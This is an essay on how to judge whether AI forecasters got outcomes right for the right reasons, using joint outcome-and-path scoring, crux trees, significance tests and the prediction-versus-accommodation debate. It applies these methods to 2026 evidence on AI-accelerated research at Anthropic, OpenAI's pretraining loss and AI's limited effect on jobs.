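(0.6 × 0.135) / (0.6 × 0.135 + 0.4 × 0.32) = 0.39

The more closely a forecaster ties the outcome to one path, the more credit she should lose if it happens by another. An organiser can measure this by asking for the probability of the intermediate event, the probability of the outcome, and the probability of the outcome both with and without the intermediate event.

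Predictions that a single model release confirms together are not independent either, so an organiser should not multiply their ratios.

### A joint score for outcome and path

Readers who want to compare forecasters, and not only to update one person's confidence, can score the outcome and the path together. The logarithmic score suits this purpose better than the Brier score. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is zero for a forecast of 100% and falls further below zero as the probability gets smaller. Like the Brier score, it gives people the best expected result when they report what they believe. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, it also splits neatly in two:

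log P(outcome and path) = log P(outcome) + log P(path given outcome)

In a hypothetical case, two groups forecast whether a model will pass a threshold and, if so, how. Group A thinks a pass is likely and will come from larger models. Group B is unsure whether a model will pass, but expects any pass to come from a new training method. A model then passes using a new training method.

| | Group A | Group B |
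|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pass | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Probability of this path, given a pass | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Probability of both | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Score for the outcome | −0.22 | −0.69 |
| Score for the path | −2.30 | −0.51 |
| Joint score (closer to zero is better) | −2.53 | −1.20 |

Group A scores better than Group B on the outcome but worse on the joint event of path and outcome. What happened was nearly four times as likely under Group B's account as under Group A's, so a reader who had trusted the two accounts equally should now give Group B's a probability of about 79%. Someone who only needs to know whether thresholds will fall can use just the first part of the score, though that part alone would have rewarded Group A for a mechanism that didn't operate.

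If no model passes, the path question has no answer, and forecasters can be scored only on the outcome. The organiser can prevent this by also listing ways of failing, such as a shortage of chips or a training method that stops working. Without such a list, the joint score covers the reasons only of people who expected fast progress.

The result depends on who draws up the paths and how finely they divide them. Suppose Group A had given 60% to larger models, 30% to better data and 10% to a new training method, while Group B had given 20%, 20% and 60%. An organiser who thinks only size matters might offer two paths, "larger models" and "anything else". Group A would have given the correct path, "anything else", 40% and Group B 80%. Their joint probabilities would be 0.32 and 0.40, and most of Group B's advantage would disappear.

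Dividing the paths more finely can reverse the result. If the organiser splits new training methods into four kinds and Group B spreads its 60% evenly over them, Group B gives 15% to the kind that succeeds, and its joint probability is 0.075. If Group A put its whole 10% on that kind, its joint probability would be 0.08. Group A would deserve some credit for naming the method, but when there are many narrow paths, somebody will name the right one by luck.

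Each side should therefore propose paths before the forecasts begin, and the organiser should combine them into one list that covers every possibility without overlap, including "several of these together" and "something else". The organiser should also state what evidence will decide between the paths. "A model trained with less than twice last year's computing power passes" is a usable description, but "Better methods are the main cause" is not, because people can keep disagreeing about causes long after they agree about the outcome.

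### Cruxes and conditional trees

Some headline outcomes are so distant that only intermediate evidence will be available for decades. In these cases, researchers look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a forecaster's mind about a larger question. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents branching diagrams of such questions, produced by AI experts. Each branch shows how likely later events are if an earlier event does or doesn't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the trees simplified Bayesian networks because they use the same conditional probabilities as Bayes' rule.

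The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). The ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus later opened that question to the public, along with the four nearer-term questions that had proved most informative about it in the study. For each of the four, it also asked forecasters how they would answer the ultimate question if the nearer-term event happened and if it did not.

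A simple way to measure how informative a question is uses the expected Brier penalty. Say a forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance, so that her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, she would raise her forecast to 30%, and if not she would lower it to 5%. Her expected penalty after learning the answer is

0.2 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.08

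so the question is worth 0.01 to her. A more alarming sign might raise her forecast to 90%, but if she thinks it has only a 1% chance of appearing, the same calculation gives about 0.006. The most dramatic question someone can think of is often less useful than a duller one that could easily go either way.

A question that is informative for one person may not help two people agree. If both give a warning sign the same probability, and one would remain more worried than the other whether or not it appeared, they can't expect the answer to bring their forecasts closer on average. Each person's current forecast is the average, weighted by probability, of the two forecasts she might hold later, so if one answer would narrow the gap, the other must widen it. A question is more promising as a crux when the two sides disagree about how likely the warning sign is.

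| | Sceptic | Worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the warning sign appears | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of disaster now | 1% | 25% |
| If the sign appears | 7% | 40% |
| If it does not | 0.3% | 2.5% |

In these invented numbers, the gap is now 24 points. It would shrink to about two points if the sign didn't appear and grow to 33 if it did. The sceptic, who doubts that the sign will appear, expects an average gap of about five points, and the worried forecaster expects about 21. Both therefore expect the answer to narrow the gap on average, though for opposite reasons.

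The Forecasting Research Institute had people worried about AI risk and sceptics work through cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds, and the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group's most informative questions tended to concern research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. Theoretical arguments usually didn't persuade the sceptics, but they said they would change their minds if real systems showed dangerous abilities. A tree built from only one group's questions would give the other group few chances to be right or wrong.

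These trees depend on people's predictions of how they will revise their forecasts in response to nearer events. Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 given that some event occurs by 2030, so the link between the two is an expert's opinion. Tetlock's experts often failed to revise their views as they had said they would, so an organiser should check whether forecasters do so when the nearer questions resolve.

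### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published two analyses that let us try these methods on a real dispute. Many people expected fast progress in 2026 because companies were buying more computing power, while others expected it because AI had begun to speed up AI researchers' work. A forecaster in either group could have predicted the year's benchmark scores correctly.

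METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

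Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic had credited human research for the gains it could identify in its Mythos model, whose developers had only weaker AI to help them.

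This evidence counts against anyone who expected progress to speed up because training runs would grow faster. It is weaker evidence against a forecaster who expected more computing power to sustain the old pace, because METR was explaining why progress sped up. A forecaster who wrote only "more computing power will bring better models" could have meant either, and it is too late for her to clarify now that the evidence is known.

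The size of the increase is also uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

The basis for the 80% figure is harder to assess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The two organisations have also disagreed about an earlier case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says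 those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders who update on the 80% figure are therefore relying on METR's judgment more than on data.

### Who expected the speed-up

The result surprised some people who had thought carefully about the mechanism. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's assessment, estimated that AI made engineers at AI companies about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of a researcher's work, research also needs computing power for experiments, and progress has sources other than better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected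 a substantial one.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, follows the same chain in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reasons that if capabilities are improving twice as fast without faster growth in computing power, algorithms must be improving roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding those improvements, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Allowing for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

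That agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up and Cotra knew roughly what the staff had said when she chose her assumptions. An earlier estimate is better evidence of foresight. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. His figure is a lower limit, so it is consistent with both Cotra's estimate and much smaller ones.

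### Other explanations for the same speed-up

More computing power may have helped in a way that doesn't show up in training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment computing power^0.45

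If labour becomes four times as productive and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its computing power for experiments, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to under half.

Forecasters could argue over who should get the credit. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI also caused the purchase. But the ideas would have been of little use without the chips. Both accounts describe the same events, and a joint score would favour whichever one the organiser had put in the list of paths.

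*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running collection of posts that now covers METR's findings, raises a more damaging objection. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models did not roughly double their pace until late 2025. Their acceleration could therefore have come from large-scale training in reasoning, which took effect a year later than at OpenAI.

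Epoch AI has found some evidence that training of this kind matters. Three of its four measures of AI capability accelerated around when reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on tasks like that, which may be why progress on them did not speed up. But this finding concerns the earlier acceleration, and AI could have contributed to the later one even if it played no part in the first.

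The strength of METR's headline estimate as evidence depends on which explanations a reader compares. Suppose a reader considers three explanations equally likely: AI is speeding up research, Anthropic has caught up with a training method, or nothing has changed apart from noise in the benchmarks. She thinks the chance of seeing an apparent doubling of pace would be 60% under the first, 50% under the second and 10% under the third. By Bayes' rule, the explanations now have probabilities of 50%, 42% and 8%. The estimate has made it much less likely that nothing changed, but it barely helps her choose between the other two explanations.

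### The fall in pretraining loss

METR's other analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), uses data from OpenAI. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

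Steady growth in computing power would not normally produce this shape, because each doubling tends to reduce loss slightly less than the last. The data could reflect a change in research, but they could also reflect a burst of computing power. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model finished around March 2026 then combined two years of ordinary human research with computing power the company had previously been unable to use. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

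The record before 2026 fits that account fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to fall with GPT-5.3. Progress in between came mostly from later stages of training. A forecaster who expected models to improve in those years because of better pretraining was right about the models but wrong about the reason. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the loss curve may be partly an artefact of measurement. The sample of code was also small, and the steep part of the curve covers only about nine months.

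Even a real fall in loss is only indirect evidence about the outcomes that people forecast. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss has broken from its earlier trend but two broader indexes of capability have not. METR researchers hypothesize that this gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If Nora had written that better pretraining would speed up progress in general, she would have been right about pretraining, but its effect on capability would still be in doubt.

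Better data is another possible cause, and neither side of the argument about computing power and AI researchers usually mentions it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computing power, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards and ended before the acceleration, so they can't explain it. But a list of paths with only "more computing power" and "better algorithms" would have left out the largest efficiency gain they measured.

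### What the rivals should predict next

Together, METR's analyses favour the view that AI is speeding up research over the view that faster-growing training runs caused the acceleration. They don't settle how much AI contributed compared with experiments, catching up on reasoning, or a delayed burst of pretraining. People who hold these views can still commit to different predictions for 2027.

| Rationale | Evidence from 2026 | What it implies for 2027 |
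|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | METR found that they don't explain Anthropic's acceleration | Progress slows soon after growth in training runs slows |
| More computing power for experiments | Tadepalli's model gives it a large share | Companies short of chips fall behind, however good their AI tools |
| AI speeding up research | METR's estimate of about 80%, on mostly unpublished evidence | Progress keeps getting faster as the tools improve |
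| Catching up on reasoning training | OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in 2025 | Anthropic's pace levels off at about twice the old one |

A steady pace in 2027 would not refute the idea that AI is speeding up research, even though the last two rationales seem to lead to opposite predictions. In Cotra's account, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Someone who thinks AI is speeding up research should say now how likely she thinks a steady pace is. If she gives it 40% and someone who credits reasoning training gives it 80%, a steady year would double the odds of the reasoning-training explanation relative to hers.

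An AI company could test more directly whether its newest models help researchers find improvements by taking the models away from randomly chosen research teams for a few weeks and comparing how many successful improvements teams find with and without them. Few companies would want to slow down their own researchers, but forecasters would learn more about the models' effect from even a small trial than from another year of rising benchmark scores.

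## Whether the stated mechanism also explains the misses

Experiments like that are rare, but most forecasters have made many forecasts, and their misses are as useful as their hits for testing a mechanism. A real mechanism implies that progress will be fast in some places and ordinary or slow in others. A forecaster who understands it should beat her rivals on the questions it concerns and have no advantage on the rest. A forecaster who just tends to predict fast progress will do better wherever progress is fast and worse wherever it is slow, whatever the causes.

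### A test across many questions

An organiser can look for this difference in four steps.

1. Collect the rationales that a group wrote before anyone knew the outcomes, and put the group's mechanism into a sentence or two.
2. Give those sentences and the list of questions to coders who, like blind graders, see neither the forecasts nor the outcomes. The coders mark the questions on which believing the mechanism should improve a forecast, if the mechanism is real.
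3. Score the group and a rival group on every question. The group wins a question if its penalty is lower than the rival's.
4. Compare the group's share of wins on marked questions with its share on unmarked ones.

A language model can do much of the reading. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), one model extracted the main causes that forecasters named in their rationales. The researchers checked and adjusted the list by hand, and a second model then tagged every mention of each cause.

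In an invented example, Group C and Group D have each competed against the same rival on 20 questions, of which coders marked ten.

| | Wins on 10 marked questions | Wins on 10 unmarked questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 8 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Group D | 9 | 3 | 0.01 |

The last column comes from a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. It takes the group's total number of wins as given. The p-value is the chance that, if those wins had fallen on the 20 questions at random, at least as many would have landed on marked ones. With w wins on marked questions and W wins in all, it is

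p = Σ C(10, k) × C(10, W − k) / C(20, W), for k from w to 10

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For Group C this is (5,400 + 2,100 + 252) / 15,504 = 0.50, and for Group D it is (1,200 + 45) / 125,970, or about 0.01.

Group C won more questions, but its record doesn't support its mechanism, because its members may be good forecasters who would beat this rival on any subject. Group D lost seven of the ten unmarked questions, and those losses help support its mechanism because they rule out a general advantage as the explanation for its nine wins.

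A high p-value does not show that a mechanism is false. Suppose a sound mechanism raises a group's chance of winning from 50% on unmarked questions to 80% on marked ones. With ten questions of each kind, the typical result would be five wins on the unmarked questions and eight on the marked ones, for which p is 0.17, so 20 questions are often too few to detect even a large effect. Counting wins also ignores their size. An organiser can instead compare the group's average advantage in Brier score on marked and unmarked questions, then shuffle the marks thousands of times to see how often a difference at least as large arises by chance.

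### When a lean passes the test

Group D's result could also come from always expecting faster progress than its rival. Suppose progress was fast on 12 of the 20 questions, and nine of those 12 were marked. A group with that habit would win exactly those 12 and get the same p-value of 0.01, even if it didn't understand what drives progress. The organiser can check for this by separating the fast outcomes from the slow ones.

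| Outcome | Wins on marked questions | Wins on unmarked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| Slow progress | 0 of 1 | 0 of 7 |

Within each row, the marks make no difference, so the lean explains Group D's whole record. If Group D had instead lost the three unmarked questions with fast outcomes and won three of the unmarked questions with slow ones, the lean could not explain its record.

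Coders should therefore also note whether the mechanism implies fast or slow progress on each question. A forecaster who thinks that models improve fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check should expect slow progress on some other tasks. If she also beats her rival on those by giving lower probabilities, a general lean toward fast progress cannot explain that success.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows that real data can easily fail to separate the two explanations. Experts' forecasts were more accurate than superforecasters' on all four AI outcomes but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. If coders had marked the four AI questions, the p-value would be 1/15, or about 0.07. But AI progress was fast and progress in both climate technologies was slow, so a lean toward predicting fast progress also fits all six results.

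A better test needs AI questions with slow outcomes. The tournament's questions on labour force participation in rich countries and on software's share of the US economy may provide some evidence in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute says they resolve. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more promising still, because Murphy and colleagues ask the same people about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects.

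### Questions that share a cause

Fisher's test assumes the questions are independent, so its p-value is too small when one strong model determines the answers to questions about several benchmarks.

Suppose a group wins eight of ten marked questions and two of ten unmarked ones, for a p-value of 0.01. But the 20 questions come in ten pairs, and both questions in a pair always have the same result because they depend on the same cause. The group has therefore won four of five marked pairs and one of five unmarked pairs, which gives a p-value of 26/252, or 0.10. In the worst case, one model release settles all the marked questions and one recession settles all the unmarked ones. That leaves only two independent results, and the p-value cannot fall below 0.50 however many questions the organiser adds.

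The remedy is to group questions by their likely common causes before looking at the outcomes, then count or shuffle whole groups instead of individual questions. This usually leaves a much smaller sample. Adding a question about a sixth mathematics benchmark to a tournament therefore helps less than adding one about hospitals or office rents.

### Fast models and slower economic change

The gap between what AI can do and what it has done to the economy is a good test case. Some forecasters expected capable models to change the economy quickly. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. For that to happen, models must become capable, businesses must adopt them, and those businesses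 must then need fewer people.

AI capabilities grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast after October 2025 as before, according to Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used in its assessment of the company.

Business use grew too, from a low base. Between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the figure had reached 25.0% by December 2026, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable because the Census Bureau began that month to ask about AI use in any business function, instead of only in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

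These figures count every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, an ongoing survey of US employees, found in August 2026 that 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day.

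Profits and jobs have changed less. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 44% said their organisations were scaling up AI, compared with 38% a year before. But the share who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at about 37%. The effects could still have grown at those companies, although the share reporting large effects was also flat, at about 6%. Meanwhile, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

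Companies also expected more job cuts than they made. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. In the next survey, 39% expected a reduction. Across the US economy, the layoff rate stayed historically low.

Different mechanisms led people to expect different combinations of these results.

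| Mechanism | Benchmarks | Business use | Jobs and profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models quickly transform the economy | Fast | Fast | Large effects soon |
| New technologies take decades to spread | Fast | Slow | Small effects for years |
| People move to checking and supervising AI | Fast | Fast | Higher productivity, few job losses |
| Job losses wait for a recession | Fast | Fast | Few layoffs until a downturn |
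| Models cannot do the work | Slow | Slow | Small effects |
| Results in 2026 | Fast | A quarter of businesses, more than they had predicted | Few layoffs, no wider effect on profits |

A forecaster who thought that models could not do the work was right about layoffs only by luck, as her misses on benchmarks show. Someone who expected capable models to transform the economy quickly has so far forecast benchmarks well and jobs poorly. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so it has not failed, but 2026 gave it little support.

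The other three mechanisms all allowed for the gap. One was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly, the explanation economists gave most often in a survey by Karger and colleagues. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, along with AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, yet their median forecast for annual economic growth was 2.5%, barely above the recent 2.4%. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably.

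If growth is 2.5%, the economists will not deserve much credit for understanding how technology spreads, because someone who had never heard of AI could have given the same number by assuming that nothing would change. A more distinctive prediction of their mechanism is that the delay should be longest in industries that have to reorganise the most work. Gallup's figures for August already vary a great deal, with 44% of employees in technology using AI every day, compared with 29% in finance and between 8% and 17% in seven other industries. An economist who had ranked industries on this basis in advance could now compare her ranking with those figures.

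Businesses took up AI faster than they had predicted, so a forecaster cannot explain the lack of layoffs by slow buying of the tools. Their ways of working seem to have changed less. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations with AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. This fits the view of the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to do more of the central tasks in a job while people spend more time supervising and verifying its work.

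### What the economists' other answers reveal

An organiser can make part of this comparison before outcomes arrive, by checking whether people's forecasts vary across questions as their stated mechanism implies. When Karger and colleagues asked economists about labour force participation, one of the most common themes in the economists' rationales was that AI would replace workers. The economists also ranked occupations by expected growth to 2030. If this expectation about AI shaped their forecasts, they should have ranked occupations lower where language models can speed up more of the tasks.

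The researchers found no such relationship, even in how the forecasts changed when people assumed rapid AI progress. The economists did expect clerical jobs to shrink and care work to grow, so AI may have influenced some of their answers. Each person also ranked only ten of the 43 occupation groups, and AI won't necessarily eliminate a job just because it speeds up many of its tasks. Still, a forecaster who writes that AI will replace workers should be able to say which ones, and her forecasts for particular jobs should be consistent with that answer.

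The survey separated AI capability from its effects by asking for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The economists' median forecast for growth to 2030 rose from 2.5% to 3.3% when they assumed rapid progress. Once experts agree on which scenario came true, an organiser can score just the forecasts for that scenario. A forecaster who misjudged AI progress but understood the economy will then score better than her overall forecast suggests.

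That separation matters because most of the economists' disagreement about long-run outcomes was about the effects of very capable AI, not how soon it would arrive. An earlier analysis by Cunningham concluded the opposite. If Karger and colleagues are right, another year of rapid benchmark gains will do little to settle economists' arguments about growth.

Businesses can forecast AI adoption well without understanding its effects. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared businesses' plans for AI with their use of it six months later. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025, their forecasts were close to the result. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

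### Prediction and accommodation

Explanations for the gap are now easy to find. In a November 2026 essay that Lichtenberg describes, the political writer Richard Hanania gave eight reasons why a manager might keep employees whose reports AI could produce, including having people to boss around and someone to share the blame. Some may be real causes, but Hanania proposed them already knowing that the layoffs had not come. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known facts accommodation, as opposed to prediction, in which the theory is developed without using those facts.

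People are usually more impressed when a theory predicts facts than when it is built to fit them, even though the facts and their logical relations to the theory are the same either way. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that the difference lies in how people build theories. A theory overfits when it follows accidental details of the data as well as the underlying pattern, so it fits the old data very well and new data badly. Someone who sees all the data before writing a theory can overfit without anyone noticing, whereas an overfitted theory would probably have failed at prediction. A successful prediction is therefore evidence that the theorist did not overfit.

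The more exceptions a theory allows, the less its fit with a forecaster's record counts as evidence for it. A record of 20 questions can show any of 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of hits and misses. The theory that more computing power brings better models fits only some of them. With a separate exception for each miss, it would fit all of them, so its fit with the actual record would not be evidence for it.

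On this account, accommodation is a problem only when people's methods fail to guard against overfitting. A forecaster can therefore revise her mechanism after a bad year if she requires one explanation to cover many results, or develops the new mechanism on half of the questions and tests it on the other half. Hanania's reasons could likewise become a testable theory. If managers keep staff for companionship and status, we would expect them to cut outside contractors sooner than employees.

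Whether a rationale predicted an outcome depends on more than its date. Dellsén (2025) notes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that philosophers once commonly distinguished prediction from accommodation by whether the theory came before the data. Others have since asked whether the theorist used the data to construct the theory. The economists who expected slow adoption had built their view on electricity and computers, so data on AI adoption could test it even if some of those data were already public. Conversely, a forecaster who sees a leaked benchmark score and writes in December that the benchmark will rise in January has made the forecast before the outcome but has shown no insight.

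In July 2023, Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but slightly overestimated economic indicators, though the economic result could have been chance. He noted that this would fit with AI advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its practical impact lags. This explanation accommodated results he already had, but it became a prediction when applied to 2026, and that year's figures broadly agree with it.

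Prieto also doubted that some of his measures had much to do with AI. Some of the questions on computing power were about a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of new papers may depend on when conferences take place. Blind coders would probably have left such questions unmarked. But dropping them only after seeing that they contradict a theory would be another way to overfit.

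So it matters that forecasters tell the truth about what they predicted. *State of the field*, a review of why novel prediction matters, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she already had. It quotes the philosopher Michael Gardner, who compared such a lie to fabricating experimental results. An AI forecaster who falsely claims in December that she had always expected slow adoption is asking readers to trust her next forecast because of a success she didn't have.

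### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that it would probably have failed if it were false. A forecaster who predicts higher benchmark scores in a year when every benchmark rises has therefore given no evidence of knowing the subject.

How severe a test is depends on which error it could have exposed. If Group C's mechanism had nothing to do with its wins, the group would still have had a 50% chance of doing as well as it did on the marked questions, so the test was not severe. Group D would have had only a 1% chance, so its test was severe against the possibility that its wins fell at random. But if most marked questions had fast outcomes, the test could not show whether the group merely tended to predict fast progress. Group D needs to pass tests against both possibilities before readers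 credit its mechanism.

A result is also weaker evidence if the organiser selected it from several. Suppose she tries ten ways of marking the questions and publishes the one that favours the group most. If the ten were independent, the chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.05 by luck could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A worthless mechanism could therefore easily pass a test that looks severe. To prevent this, organisers should publish the marks and the measure that will settle each question before the questions resolve.

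A forecaster who can choose the measure of AI adoption afterwards will rarely have to admit a miss. Looking back on 2026, they could say that a quarter of US businesses used AI, citing the Census Bureau, or that nearly nine in ten organisations did, citing Tinkoff and colleagues, whose respondents came disproportionately from large companies.

### Blaming an auxiliary assumption

Every forecast depends on auxiliary assumptions as well as a mechanism, such as that businesses will buy the new models and that governments will allow them to. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that, because predictions rely on such assumptions, a failed experiment shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later argued that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers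 now call this difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem.

In an AI forecast, the logic runs as follows:

If the stated mechanism and every auxiliary assumption hold, the predicted outcome happens. When it does not happen, the mechanism or at least one of the assumptions is false.

A forecaster who expected mass layoffs in 2026 can keep her mechanism by saying that one of her assumptions was wrong. Lichtenberg reports an explanation of this kind from Goldman Sachs economists, who think automation destroys few jobs while the economy is healthy and many more when it slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

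Goldman's defence is better than most because two of its economists wrote in October 2025 that the full effects of AI might not appear until a recession, so they could not have been inventing an excuse for 2026. By contrast, Amodei has since argued that when AI automates most of a job, people may do more of the part that remains. That may well be true, but it changes his mechanism, so any forecast based on it should be scored separately from his earlier ones.

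Even an assumption stated in advance can delay the test of a mechanism for too long. Goldman does not forecast a recession in 2027, so its claim may go untested for years, although US employers unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026. Even a sharp fall in office jobs during the next recession would be weak evidence about AI, since routine jobs fell in earlier recessions without it. Goldman's economists could set a harder test by naming the occupations that AI should affect most and predicting that those will shrink more than equally routine ones that AI can't do. The organiser could then compare the two groups.

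The best reply to Duhem and Quine is that forecasters can list their auxiliary assumptions in advance. Suppose a forecaster named Rosa says in January 2026 that AI will cause large cuts in office jobs by December, and lists the assumptions behind her forecast.

| Assumption | Rosa's probability | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses adopt AI at least as fast as they plan to | 85% | Compare their plans with later use |
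| No new law prevents employers from using it | 95% | Read the laws |
| Employers cut staff without waiting for a recession | 60% | Compare layoffs at heavy and light users of AI |

If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.60, or 48%. If Rosa thinks the job cuts need all three, a forecast of 80% is inconsistent with these probabilities. Listing a likely excuse therefore obliges her to lower her forecast before she knows whether she will need the excuse.

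The list also lets others check her excuse. She could not blame slow adoption for her miss, since businesses used AI more than they had planned. She could blame the last assumption if layoffs were no higher at companies that used AI heavily. But she would then have to apply the same correction to her other forecasts, including any that came true because she made the opposite assumption.

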